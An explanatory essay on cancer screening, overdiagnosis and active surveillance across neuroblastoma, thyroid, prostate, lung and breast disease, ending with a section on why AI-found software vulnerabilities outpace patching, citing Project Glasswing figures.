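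Two studies came close to this scale. Woods led one in Quebec, which offered tests at three weeks and six months to nearly 477,000 children born between 1989 and 1994 and compared their death rate with those of unscreened children elsewhere in North America. The other, in Germany, tested about 1.5 million children at around the age of one and used the states without screening as a control group. Both teams published their results in 2002, and neither found fewer deaths. The German figures show why:

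| Per 100,000 children | Screened | Control area |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced (stage 4) neuroblastoma | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Deaths from neuroblastoma | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Screening found 149 tumours, and the investigators estimated that it overdiagnosed 7 children for every 100,000 tested. That is about 100 children, or two-thirds of those whose cancer the test found. These children did not need surgery or chemotherapy, both of which are dangerous for a one-year-old. The test also missed many of the aggressive tumours, which probably grew too quickly for a single test to catch. The final German results, published in 2021 after some 20 years of follow-up, again showed no reduction in deaths.

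Neither study assigned children at random, so the regions could have differed in other ways. Japanese studies also had conflicting results. In 2008, Eiso Hiyama and colleagues reported lower mortality among children born after screening began. But treatment was improving over the same period, so comparing them with children born earlier is less reliable than comparing them with children of the same age in a neighbouring region. Japan's government stopped the national programme in 2003, thirty years after the first tests in Kyoto, citing the risk of overdiagnosis and the lack of evidence that screening prevented deaths. Most local authorities stopped testing within the following year (*Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality*).

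### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

In 1999 the South Korean government began a national programme to screen for common cancers. Thyroid cancer was never part of an official screening programme, but clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the neck as an extra, typically for $30 to $50. Women often had one at the same appointment as their breast screening, according to *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer*.

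In 2011, doctors in South Korea diagnosed thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate (*Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*). More than 40,000 people were diagnosed that year, and it had become the most common cancer in Korean women. About 400 people a year died of the disease, and the death rate hardly changed.

A nationwide study by Sohee Park and colleagues, published in the BMJ in 2016, found that South Korea's thyroid cancer rate rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2008, and that tumours under 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the increase. Many people have small thyroid cancers and never know it. When Finnish pathologists cut the thyroids from 101 autopsies into thin slices in the 1980s, they found cancer in 36%. Scanning large numbers of healthy people will therefore find many of these cancers.

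An increase in the disease itself cannot explain much of the rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea. Regions that scanned more people diagnosed more thyroid cancer, with no corresponding difference in deaths (*A decade of thyroidology*). A true epidemic would also have produced more large tumours and, eventually, more deaths, unless surgery prevented almost exactly as many deaths as the epidemic would have caused. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review, considers obesity and environmental exposures as further causes of the worldwide rise in thyroid cancer, and they may contribute something to it.

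Nearly all the patients had surgery, and most had the whole thyroid removed and must take replacement hormones for life. Among more than 15,000 Koreans who had the operation, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a lack of the hormone that controls calcium in the blood, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. If those rates held for 40,000 patients in a single year, surgery would have left about 4,400 with hypoparathyroidism and 800 with a paralysed vocal cord, while the cancer itself kills about 400 people a year.

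In March 2014 eight doctors published an open letter advising healthy people not to have the scan. Newspapers and television covered it widely, and other doctors, especially thyroid surgeons, objected. Over the following year thyroid cancer operations fell by about 35% and new diagnoses by about 30%. The speed of these drops is some of the best evidence that the scans caused the epidemic, because obesity and pollution do not change that quickly.

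### Screening that prevents deaths

Screening saves lives in some cases. The European prostate trial began in 1993 and offered half the participants repeated blood tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level often rises when a man has prostate cancer. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 after a median of 23 years. Deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the group invited for screening.

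In the trial, screening prevented 22 deaths for every 10,000 men invited, or one for every 456. It also led to about 260 extra diagnoses per 10,000 men, or 12 for each death prevented. Many of the additional men diagnosed had surgery or radiotherapy they did not need, and both can cause impotence or incontinence. Men who know these numbers could reasonably make different choices about screening, depending on how they weigh a small chance of avoiding death from cancer against a larger chance of living for years with side effects.

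Derek Rosario, a urologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data*, points out that about half the men had died, whether or not they were offered screening. This is weak evidence against screening here, though sceptics often cite it. When half the men die, chance alone would typically make the death rates of two groups this size differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. Screening reduced prostate cancer deaths by 0.22 points, so even if all of those men went on to live much longer, the benefit could easily have failed to show up in total deaths.

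Two other large trials seemed to contradict the European one. According to *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer*, 60% of the men invited in the British trial did not have the test, and 10–15% of the comparison group had it anyway. In the American trial, most men in the comparison group had PSA tests outside the study, so it mainly compared more screening with slightly less. The British trial did find a small benefit after 15 years, when 0.69% of the invited men had died of prostate cancer, compared with 0.78% of the others. These trials are better evidence about the effect of inviting men once, or of adding to existing testing, than about regular screening.

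The evidence for screening heavy smokers for lung cancer is stronger. The US National Lung Screening Trial compared three yearly CT scans, which build up a detailed picture from many X-rays, with three ordinary chest X-rays in more than 50,000 current and former heavy smokers. CT reduced the death rate from lung cancer by about 20% within seven years and prevented 88 deaths, about one for every 300 people scanned. A later study of four American health systems, described in *East–West Disparities in Lung Cancer Screening*, found more early cancers, fewer late ones and no significant rise in the total, which is what effective screening should produce outside a trial.

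Heavy smokers benefit much more from screening because lung cancer is a serious threat to them. Of the 88 deaths that screening prevented, only one was among the fifth of participants at lowest risk.

### Why estimates of overdiagnosis differ

Researchers looking at the same screening programme can reach very different estimates of overdiagnosis, mainly because lead time looks like overdiagnosis at first. A new programme finds cancers that would otherwise have appeared over several years, along with cancers that would never have appeared without screening. Both are included in the initial excess of cancers in the screened group.

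Duffy and Parmar (2013), in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, simulated a programme with no overdiagnosis at all, in which screening brought diagnoses forward by an average of 40 months. It still produced a large excess of cancers. Their model assumes that lead times follow an exponential distribution, so the share of screen-detected cancers that would still not have caused symptoms after $t$ months is

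$$e^{-t/40}$$

A researcher who stopped counting after five years would wrongly classify 22% of the cancers found at the last screening as overdiagnosed. After ten years, the share would be 5%.

The European prostate trial shows the same effect with real patients. After about nine years, 8.2% of the screened group and 4.8% of the control group had been diagnosed with prostate cancer, a ratio of 1.7. After 23 years the ratio had fallen to 1.3, because many men in the control group had since developed symptoms or had a test. Extra diagnoses per death prevented also fell, from 48 at nine years to 18 at 16 years and 12 at 23 years, partly because the benefit took so long to appear. In 2009, the harm relative to the benefit seemed four times as large as it does now.

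Estimates also depend on what researchers divide by. A ratio of 1.3 means 130 cancers in a screened group for every 100 in a control group of the same size. The 30 extra cancers are 30% of the number expected without screening, but 23% of all cancers in the screened group. If the screening test found 60 of the 130, the 30 extra cancers are half of those found by screening. In 2012 a British panel chaired by Michael Marmot used the same breast screening trials to calculate that overdiagnosis made up 11% of all cancers found from the first invitation to the end of follow-up, and 19% of those found during the years of screening. A woman deciding whether to have a mammogram probably wants a figure for cancers found during screening, but newspapers seldom say which figure they are quoting.

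Researchers studying whole populations also have to assume how much cancer there would have been without screening, whereas in a randomised trial they can count it in the control group. But trials can underestimate overdiagnosis if people in the control group get screened on their own initiative, and the careful protocols used in trials may prevent some of the unnecessary treatment that happens in ordinary hospitals.

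### Lung scans for people who have never smoked

Over the past two decades, hospitals in Taiwan, South Korea and China have promoted CT scans to people who have never smoked. Taiwan's national insurance did not cover these scans from 2004 to 2018, the period Gao and colleagues studied. Hospitals sold them for $150 to $230, or gave them away to groups such as teachers and firefighters, and earned money from the insured tests and operations that followed. Much of the advertising targeted women, fewer than 5% of whom smoke.

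Gao and colleagues used Taiwan's cancer registry, insurance claims and death records to find out what happened to these women.

| Women in Taiwan | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage diagnoses per 100,000 | 2.3 (2004) | 14.4 (2018) |
| Late-stage diagnoses per 100,000 | 18.7 (2004) | 19.3 (2018) |
| Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 | 17 (2004) | 16 (2018) |
| Five-year survival | 18% (diagnosed in 2004) | 40% (diagnosed in 2013) |
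| Lung operations a year | about 800 (2000) | about 8,000 (2018) |

Survival more than doubled, making Taiwan's rate among the highest in the world, but women were about as likely to die of lung cancer as before. Gao and colleagues estimate that 7,000 to 12,000 women were overdiagnosed. They do not rule out a small benefit, because deaths fell slightly, but better treatment or less second-hand smoke could also explain the fall.

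*Lung cancer screening in people who have never smoked* (Welch, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds data from South Korea and Shanghai, where early-stage diagnoses in women also rose without a fall in late-stage ones. CT scans in East Asia have found lung cancer in about 2% of people who never smoked, compared with about 1% of the heavy smokers in the randomised trials. Heavy smokers are many times more likely to die of lung cancer, so it is very hard to believe that both groups have the same disease. Treatment was often hasty. In one Taiwanese study, 92% of the patients who had tissue examined after a scan went straight to surgery, without a needle biopsy or a wait to see whether the spot grew. In the United States, about a quarter of patients have a major complication after this kind of surgery.

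Supporters of screening reply that it may be too early to see late-stage cancers decline. That would require CT to find cancers 10 to 20 years before symptoms, but the trials in smokers suggest it finds them two years before or less. Even with 10 to 20 years' warning, many older patients would die of something else before symptoms appeared, so they would still have been overdiagnosed.

In *LDCT screening for lung cancer in East Asian never-smokers*, Xu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue more carefully that population figures may overstate overdiagnosis because treatments and exposures other than tobacco have changed, and that scanning only high-risk people could do more good than harm if doctors leave slow-growing spots alone. The second point is plausible but untested. The first is less convincing for Taiwan, because air pollution and second-hand smoke were declining there and an increase in real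 disease would hardly have been limited to the early stages.

Other evidence for screening never-smokers has the faults described earlier. The ASCO Post's *One-Time Low-Dose CT Screening May Reduce Lung Cancer Mortality* reports on a Chinese study in which 81.5% of cancers in the screened group were at stage I, compared with 25.1% in the unscreened group, and patients whose cancer was found by a scan survived much longer. Overdiagnosis alone could produce both results. Welch and colleagues want a randomised trial that selects people by age alone. The trial would be expensive, but cheaper than scanning a whole population for decades without knowing whether screening helps.

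### One blood test for many cancers

The newest large trial, NHS-Galleri, tested a much more ambitious idea, a blood test called Galleri from the American company GRAIL. It checks for DNA fragments with chemical marks typical of tumours and predicts which part of the body they came from. GRAIL paid for the trial, in which 142,250 people in England aged 50 to 77 gave blood once a year for three years. The laboratory tested the samples from half of them and stored the rest.

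The test did fairly well as a detector. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports a specificity of 99.55%, and 937 of the 1,801 positive results (52%) led to a cancer diagnosis. The positive predictive value fell from 58% in the first year to 46% in the third, as one would expect after the first round removed many of the existing cancers and lowered the base rate. However, the sensitivity was only about 31%, so the test missed more than two-thirds of the cancers diagnosed within a year of testing.

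The trial's main aim was to reduce diagnoses at stages III and IV, when a cancer has usually spread, across 12 types that cause most cancer deaths. The designers had expected a fall of about 20%. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate was 3% higher in the tested group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

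| Stage at diagnosis, 12 cancer types | Tested | Not tested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | 647 | 559 | +88 |
| III | 360 | 287 | +73 |
| IV | 341 | 394 | −53 |
| Total | 1,348 | 1,240 | +108 |

The test may have caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. The reduction in stage IV diagnoses grew each year, from 9% in the first to 26% in the third, and 225 people in the tested group learned of their cancer through an emergency visit, compared with 286 in the other group. These changes could lead to fewer deaths, but they may not. In a British trial of ovarian cancer screening in roughly 200,000 women, the main screening method reduced stage IV diagnoses by about a quarter but did not reduce deaths from the disease.

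That still leaves 108 extra cancers. Some would have appeared later anyway, and some may be overdiagnosed. Sasieni and colleagues cannot yet tell how many belong to each group, but they think early detection is the more likely explanation, because tumours that release DNA into the blood tend to be aggressive. They also cite a study in which early-stage patients with positive results survived no longer than average, whereas overdiagnosed patients should survive unusually well. The argument is sensible, but it relies on case-control studies, which mostly test people who already know they have cancer. Those patients may differ from people whose cancer only a blood test would have found.

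The accompanying editorial, quoted by Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening. Mass testing may also affect people who never take the test. A JAMA study, summarised by epocrates, compared the eight English regions in the trial with the other thirteen and found modest increases in the share of patients with suspected cancer who waited more than 28 days for an answer. The extra referrals may have used up scans and appointments that patients with symptoms needed. The investigators plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final visits, although the trial may be too small to detect a difference.

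## What did doctors do with cancers that might never need treatment?

Doctors who find a small cancer that appears to be growing slowly usually can't tell whether it would ever harm the patient, but it is often safe to wait. In active surveillance, they monitor the tumour regularly and treat it only if it progresses. This spares many overdiagnosed patients an operation, but it depends on catching dangerous tumours while doctors can still cure them. In watchful waiting, by contrast, the doctor expects only to relieve symptoms, usually because the patient is too old or ill to benefit from a cure.

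A simple calculation shows what studies of surveillance need to measure. Compare patients whom doctors monitor with similar patients whom they treat at once. Let $d$ be the fall in the share who ever have treatment, and $v$ the rise in the share whom the delay harms. If treatment does harm $H$ and a harmful delay does harm $L$, surveillance is better when

$$dH>vL,\quad\text{or}\quad \frac{L}{H}<\frac{d}{v}$$

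This leaves out the burden of the repeated tests, which can be considerable.

### How surveillance works

*From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos et al., 2026) describes the current European guidelines for active surveillance of prostate cancer. A man qualifies if his biopsy shows only grade group 1, the lowest of five grades, his PSA is below 10 nanograms per millilitre and the tumour seems confined to the prostate. Certain aggressive growth patterns under the microscope rule him out. If he is likely to live less than ten years, the guidelines recommend watchful waiting instead.

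The table compares these rules with those of two studies. One is COMET, an American trial for women with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast. The other is a programme at Kuma Hospital in Kobe, Japan, for thyroid cancers up to 10 mm across.

| | Prostate (European guidelines) | DCIS (COMET) | Thyroid (Kuma Hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Lowest grade, low PSA, no sign of spread | Women aged 40 and over with low-risk DCIS | Adults with a tumour up to 10 mm and no sign of spread |
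| Regular checks | PSA at least every 6 months, biopsy every 2–3 years | Mammogram twice a year | Ultrasound once or twice a year |
| What leads to treatment | A biopsy that confirms progression | Invasive cancer | Growth of 3 mm or more on two scans in a row, or spread to a lymph node |

A rapid rise in PSA or a worrying MRI scan should lead to another biopsy, not straight to surgery.

Many men under surveillance for prostate cancer eventually have treatment. Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues report on 2,155 such men in the Canary PASS study. Within ten years, an estimated 43% had a biopsy that showed a higher grade and 49% had treatment, but only 1.4% developed metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body) and 0.1% died of prostate cancer.

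### The ethics of leaving a cancer alone

When surgeons remove every tumour they find, nobody learns which ones would have stayed harmless. The review *Ductal carcinoma in situ* argues that only long-term follow-up of untreated patients can show the disease's natural course. But such follow-up means leaving a known cancer, or something that may become one, in a patient's body.

Withholding treatment can do serious harm, as a study in New Zealand showed. From the mid-1960s Herbert Green, a gynaecologist in Auckland, withheld standard treatment from women with carcinoma in situ of the cervix because he wrongly believed it rarely became invasive. Many of the women did not know they were in a study, and Green continued as evidence against his belief accumulated. In 2008 Margaret McCredie and colleagues estimated that 31% of the women who had only a small biopsy developed invasive cancer within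 30 years, compared with under 1% of those who had adequate treatment.

In later studies, researchers asked patients for consent and decided in advance what would lead to treatment. In ProtecT, a British prostate cancer trial, staff told men that their cancer might progress undetected and that they might miss the chance of a cure (*Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety*). Staff also admitted there was little evidence on how best to monitor the disease. Even so, 1,643 of the 2,664 eligible men agreed to have their treatment assigned at random.

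### ProtecT: fifteen years of prostate cancer

Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report how these men fared after a median of 15 years. PSA tests had found their cancers between 1999 and 2009, when they were 50 to 69 years old. Men in the monitoring group had a PSA test every three months for the first year and every six to twelve months after that. A PSA rise of at least 50% within a year, or any concern from the patient or doctor, led to a review.

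| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men assigned | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Died of any cause | 124 (22.8%) | 117 (21.2%) | 115 (21.1%) |
| Developed metastases | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy by the end | 333 (61.1%) | 500 (90.4%) | 504 (92.5%) |

The differences in prostate cancer deaths could easily be due to chance, but with only 45 such deaths, the trial cannot show that the three options are equally safe. Its results are compatible with surgery reducing prostate cancer deaths by as much as 69% or increasing them by as much as 39%. Even a 69% reduction would save only about two men in every 100 over 15 years, because so few died of the disease.

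Metastases were about twice as common under monitoring. In the monitoring group, 29 fewer men in every 100 had surgery or radiotherapy than in the surgery group, and about 5 more developed metastases, so $d/v$ is about 6. On these figures, a man who thinks metastases are more than six times as bad as the side effects of treatment should prefer surgery. These side effects are common and lasting. *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* reports that surgery did more damage than monitoring to continence and sexual function, and that radiotherapy did more damage than monitoring to sexual and bowel function.

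The extra metastases may still lead to extra deaths. Of the 22 monitored men who had metastases at ten years, only 3 had died of prostate cancer by 15 years, perhaps because of newer drugs. A typical participant was 62 at diagnosis, so many survivors could live another decade or more.

The trial also showed how often biopsies underestimate a tumour. At first, about 77% of the men seemed to have low-risk disease, but newer methods of assessment put up to a third of the group at intermediate or high risk. In 32% of the 488 men who had their prostate removed within a year, pathologists found a higher grade than the biopsy had shown. About half of the men who developed metastases had started with the lowest grade.

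In one way the low death rate is more reassuring because ProtecT included many men whom doctors would now consider too risky for surveillance. Its monitoring was also cruder than today's, relying mostly on PSA tests and using no MRI scans. Modern surveillance should do better, but no trial of this length has compared it with immediate treatment.

### Small thyroid cancers in Kobe

In 1993, years before South Korea's surge in thyroid operations, the surgeon Akira Miyauchi of Kuma Hospital proposed leaving small thyroid cancers in place. He knew that autopsies often turned up thyroid cancer, and a screening study had found it in 3.5% of healthy Japanese women. He reasoned that most of these tumours would never progress, and that surgeons could safely operate later on the few that did (*Early Diagnosis of Low-Risk Papillary Thyroid Cancer Results Rather in Overtreatment*).

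*Long-Term Outcomes of Active Surveillance and Immediate Surgery for Adult Patients* (Miyauchi, Ito and colleagues, 2023) reports thirty years of results. Of 5,646 patients with thyroid cancer, 3,222 chose surveillance and 2,424 had surgery within a year. Among the monitored tumours, 4.7% had grown by 3 mm or more after ten years, and 6.6% after twenty. At ten years, cancer had spread to or returned in the lymph nodes of 1.1% of the surveillance group and 0.4% of the surgery group. Nobody in either group died of thyroid cancer.

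Surveillance spared about 88% of patients an operation, but an extra 0.7% had affected lymph nodes, so $d/v$ is about 125. Surgeons can usually remove the affected nodes successfully. Even at this specialist hospital, 0.9% of patients who had immediate surgery were left with a permanently paralysed vocal cord.

The patients were not assigned at random. Those under surveillance were older and had smaller tumours, and both differences favour surveillance. The surveillance group's median follow-up was only 7.3 years, so the 20-year figures rest on far fewer people. By the end of 2022, the hospital had lost contact with 26% of the surveillance group and 14% of the surgery group, partly because people stayed away during the pandemic. These weaknesses could hide a small difference between the groups but are unlikely to hide a large one, because thyroid cancer killed none of the patients the hospital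 could trace.

By following untreated tumours, doctors also learned which ones were more likely to grow. *Thyroid-Stimulating Hormone, Age, and Tumor Size are Risk Factors for Progression*, based on 2,705 Kuma patients, found faster growth in people under 40, in tumours of at least 9 mm and in patients with higher levels of thyroid-stimulating hormone. An older patient therefore has more reason to wait than a younger one. At Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, which accepted tumours up to 15 mm, an estimated 12.1% had grown by 3 mm within five years (*Conservative management of low-risk papillary thyroid carcinoma*), about four times the rate at Kuma.

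### COMET: two years of DCIS

The evidence on DCIS is much newer. Mammograms find most cases, and *Trends in Nonsurgical Management for Low-Risk, Hormone Receptor–Positive Ductal Carcinoma In Situ* gives estimates that 20% to 40% of untreated cases become invasive within ten years. Those estimates are shaky because nearly all patients have had surgery.

The COMET trial randomly assigned nearly 1,000 women to monitoring or standard care, which meant surgery with or without radiotherapy. Women in both groups could take hormone-blocking drugs. After two years, 4.2% of the monitoring group and 5.9% of the standard group had invasive cancer in the same breast (19 and 27 cancers) (*Active monitoring with or without endocrine therapy for low risk*). Monitoring met the trial's criterion for being no worse than surgery, and Cancer Health reports that anxiety, depression and quality of life were similar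 in the two groups.

The more likely explanation is that surgery uncovers invasive cancers that were already there, not that leaving DCIS in place prevents cancer. A biopsy takes only a small sample, and by some estimates it misses invasive disease in up to 26% of patients. Pathologists find these cancers at once when surgeons remove the whole area, but in the monitoring group they may go unnoticed until they show up on a mammogram.

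Many women also did not follow their assignment. Only 264 of the 473 in the standard group had surgery for DCIS, while 82 of the 484 in the monitoring group had it. This made the two groups' treatment more alike, which could hide a real difference in their outcomes.

Two years is also very short. Thorat (2025) points out in *COMETgazing* that the median time to invasive cancer was 4.9 years among women in an earlier trial who had surgery but no further treatment. The investigators chose two years to check quickly that monitoring was not missing many cancers. Their leader, Shelley Hwang, told The Hospitalist that the results were not "quite practice-changing yet".

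A Japanese trial, LORETTA, gives more reason for caution. Women with low-risk DCIS took the hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen instead of having surgery. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports that an estimated 9.8% had developed invasive cancer by five years, above the trial's safety limit of 7%. This may be consistent with COMET, where about 10% of the monitoring group would have invasive cancer after five years if cases kept appearing at the rate seen so far. A Dutch trial, LORD, is designed to compare monitoring with surgery after ten years.

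### Patients and doctors who choose treatment anyway

Surveillance only helps people who can tolerate it. In the ProtecT trial, about 30% of the monitored men had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, often without any sign that their cancer had progressed. Hamdy and colleagues think anxiety, the patient's or the doctor's, probably explains this.

Of the 394 Kuma Hospital patients who began surveillance and later had surgery, 94 had it because the disease had progressed, 58 because they wanted it, and 79 for other reasons, such as a second thyroid condition. The remaining 163, the largest group, had surgery because the doctor preferred to operate. *Trends in the Implementation of Active Surveillance for Low-Risk Papillary Thyroid Microcarcinomas* (Ito, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that some of the hospital's doctors were slow to accept surveillance.

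Early surgery may still be a reasonable choice, despite its side effects, for someone who would otherwise worry for years. But on average, monitoring does not seem to cause much distress. A review of 34 studies, which Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues cite, found no consistent psychological harm, although only five of the studies were of high quality.

A more serious danger is that patients under surveillance are not actually monitored. Insurance claims showed that only 39% of older American men who at first had no treatment for prostate cancer had begun regular monitoring within a year, though some of the others may have been under watchful waiting. A study of 21,282 Ontario men with low-grade prostate cancer found that those who started with surveillance died of the disease at a 66% higher rate than those treated at once, a gap of about one percentage point after ten years. The men were not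 assigned at random, but the result is less reassuring than the 0.1% in Canary PASS, where a research protocol ensured regular tests.

American doctors have nonetheless come to prefer surveillance. In one large registry, the share of low-risk prostate cancer patients managed this way rose from 26.5% in 2014 to 59.6% in 2021. That share ranged from 4% to 78% across practices, so a man's treatment still depended heavily on which urologist he saw.

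### Finding and reporting fewer tumours

Doctors can also avoid making the diagnosis. Under American guidelines from 2017, even the most suspicious-looking thyroid nodules generally need a biopsy only if they measure at least 10 mm, and mildly suspicious ones only if they measure at least 25 mm. The median tumour in Kuma's surveillance group measured 7 mm, so under these guidelines most of those patients would never have learned that they had cancer.

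Higher thresholds miss some dangerous tumours. In the American lung screening trial, radiologists counted any spot of 4 mm or more as a positive result. Paul Pinsky and colleagues later applied newer rules, with a limit of 6 mm for most solid spots, to the same scans. False positives on the first scan fell from 26.6% to 12.8% of people without cancer, but the share of cancers detected also fell, from 93.5% to 84.9%.

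MRI offers a better trade-off for prostate cancer because it shows larger, high-grade tumours more clearly than harmless ones. In a Swedish trial published by Jonas Hugosson and colleagues in 2022, some men with raised PSA had a biopsy only if MRI showed a suspicious area. This halved diagnoses of the lowest-grade cancers, from 1.2% to 0.6% of men. More serious cancers were diagnosed in 0.9% of men, compared with 1.1% without this approach.

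Radiologists can also choose not to recommend follow-up for small findings. Since 2015 the American College of Radiology has advised that a thyroid nodule under 15 mm, seen by chance on a CT scan of someone aged 35 or over, needs no further tests unless it looks suspicious. This prevents much needless surgery, but the patient has no say. It seems acceptable if the risk is very small and the rule is public, so that patients who want to know can ask.

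### Should the mildest prostate tumours be called cancer?

Doctors have renamed some low-grade tumours of the bladder, cervix and thyroid. Since 2012, several groups have proposed doing the same for grade group 1 prostate cancer. Suggested names include "acinar neoplasm" and "prostatic neoplasm of low malignant potential", which *Rethinking Gleason 6 Prostate Cancer* (Kovac, Weiss and Arap, 2025) proposed.

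Scott Eggener, a urologist and leading advocate of renaming the lowest-risk prostate cancers, argues that a disease's name should reflect how it behaves. UroToday's *ASCO GU 2024* (2024) lists his evidence. None of 14,000 men with purely grade group 1 tumours had cancer in the lymph nodes, and none of 12,000 who had surgery died of prostate cancer within 15 years. He thinks the word "cancer" frightens men into unnecessary treatment and puts others off screening. In 2026 he and his colleagues published a model in which a new name prevented 2,400 American deaths a year (Lorenz, *Changing the Name of Lowest-Risk Prostate Cancer Could Save Lives*, 2026).

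UCLA Health's *Should lowest-risk prostate ‘cancer’ still be called cancer?* acknowledges that this number depends on assumptions about how men and doctors would react. The European screening trial prevented one death for every 456 men invited. At that rate, preventing 2,400 deaths a year would require about 1.1 million more American men to start screening every year, which is a large effect to expect from renaming the disease.

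Opponents of the new name reply that the tumour is cancer. The pathologist Jonathan Epstein points out in MDedge's *Point/Counterpoint* that it looks like higher-grade cancer under the microscope and can grow around nerves and out of the prostate. Others worry that men would stop attending check-ups if the tumour were no longer called cancer, or that insurers might stop paying for them. *Dr. Catalona's opinion on the debate about renaming Gleason grade group 1* adds that overtreatment is already declining as surveillance spreads, so a new name would now achieve less than it once might have.

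The most important objection is that biopsies can miss a worse cancer. Eggener's figures come largely from prostates that surgeons had removed, so pathologists could check that they contained nothing worse. A man deciding whether to have surgery has only a few needle samples, and in ProtecT these underestimated the grade in about a third of the men who had early surgery. Nicolás Villareal Trujillo, a Colombian urologist, says in UroToday's *Considerations for renaming indolent prostate cancer in different practice settings* that about half of the grade group 1 results he receives change when a specialist reviews them. Other test results may also point to a worse cancer. In a study of 117,162 men with this grade on biopsy, about 15% had intermediate- or high-risk disease, according to a patient group's summary, IPCSG's *New Research Challenges "Low-Risk" Label for Grade Group 1 Prostate Cancer*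 (2025).

Renaming the thyroid tumour avoided this problem because pathologists can give the new name only after examining the whole tumour. By then the patient has had an operation, although the name may spare them a second one. To do much good, a new name for prostate tumours would have to come before surgery, when doctors are least sure that it is correct. Eggener is probably right about pure grade group 1 tumours, but until biopsies can identify them more reliably, the case for keeping the word "cancer" on the biopsy report is stronger.

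Many more men may soon receive such a report. In November 2026 the American Cancer Society advised routine PSA screening for all men over 50, and from 45 for those at high risk. Specialists were still disputing that advice in December (The Cancer Letter's *Otis Brawley and Ruth Etzioni debate new ACS prostate cancer screening guidelines* (2026)). Whether the extra diagnoses do more good than harm will depend heavily on how many of these men get proper surveillance.

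## Why do known software flaws stay unfixed?

Known software flaws mostly stay unfixed because the capacity to check flaws, write patches and install them is scarce. Patching nearly always leaves the software's owner better off, unlike treating a low-grade prostate tumour, which may leave the patient worse off.

Looking for flaws now costs far less than reviewing and fixing them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on each finding, reviewing them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including any fixes.

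### Scanners since 1995

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a free program that probed the computers on a network for a short list of well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix each one. Critics feared that it would help intruders more than administrators, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over it. The wave of break-ins the critics predicted never came, but administrators were slow to fix the weaknesses. When Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent sites in late 1996, including banks and newspapers, roughly two-thirds had serious weaknesses.

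Nessus, a free scanner that Renaud Deraison released in 1998, could test for many more flaws, and volunteers added tests as new flaws became public. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which began in 1999, gave each publicly known flaw a number, so that people could match scanner results to patches. Scanners like Nessus detect known flaws in installed software, and the remedy is usually to install an existing patch.

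Other tools look for flaws that nobody has found yet. Static analysers read a program's code without running it, and fuzzers feed a program malformed input until it crashes. In 2016 Google started OSS-Fuzz, which runs fuzzers continuously on open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). AI models can now search for flaws too, and can often write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Stenberg points out that the number of people who repair open-source software has grown much more slowly than the ability to find flaws.

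### Six stages

A flaw goes through six stages before users are safe from it. The maintainers in the table are the programmers, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project.

| Stage | Who does the work | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Researchers, scanners, AI models | Very little |
| Confirmed | Security specialists or maintainers | Somebody has to reproduce each flaw and judge whether an attacker could use it |
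| Reported | Whoever found it | Writing a clear report, and maintainers who cannot take any more |
| Fixed | Maintainers | Too few people with too little time |
| Released | Maintainers | Testing and the release schedule |
| Installed | Everyone who runs the software | Testing, downtime, and not knowing that the software is there |

The second stage is most of what security teams call triage, which means checking findings and ranking them by urgency. It takes skill because a crash may be real but harmless, or may happen only when somebody uses the program in a way its makers have warned against.

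### Project Glasswing

The best public measurements of these stages come from Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, and began adding about 150 more in June. These organisations use the model to search their own software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes a dashboard that counts those findings at each stage (Anthropic, 2026).

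The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Coopersmith's mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), which recorded the dashboard's first totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | – | 6,009 |
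| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review (included above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

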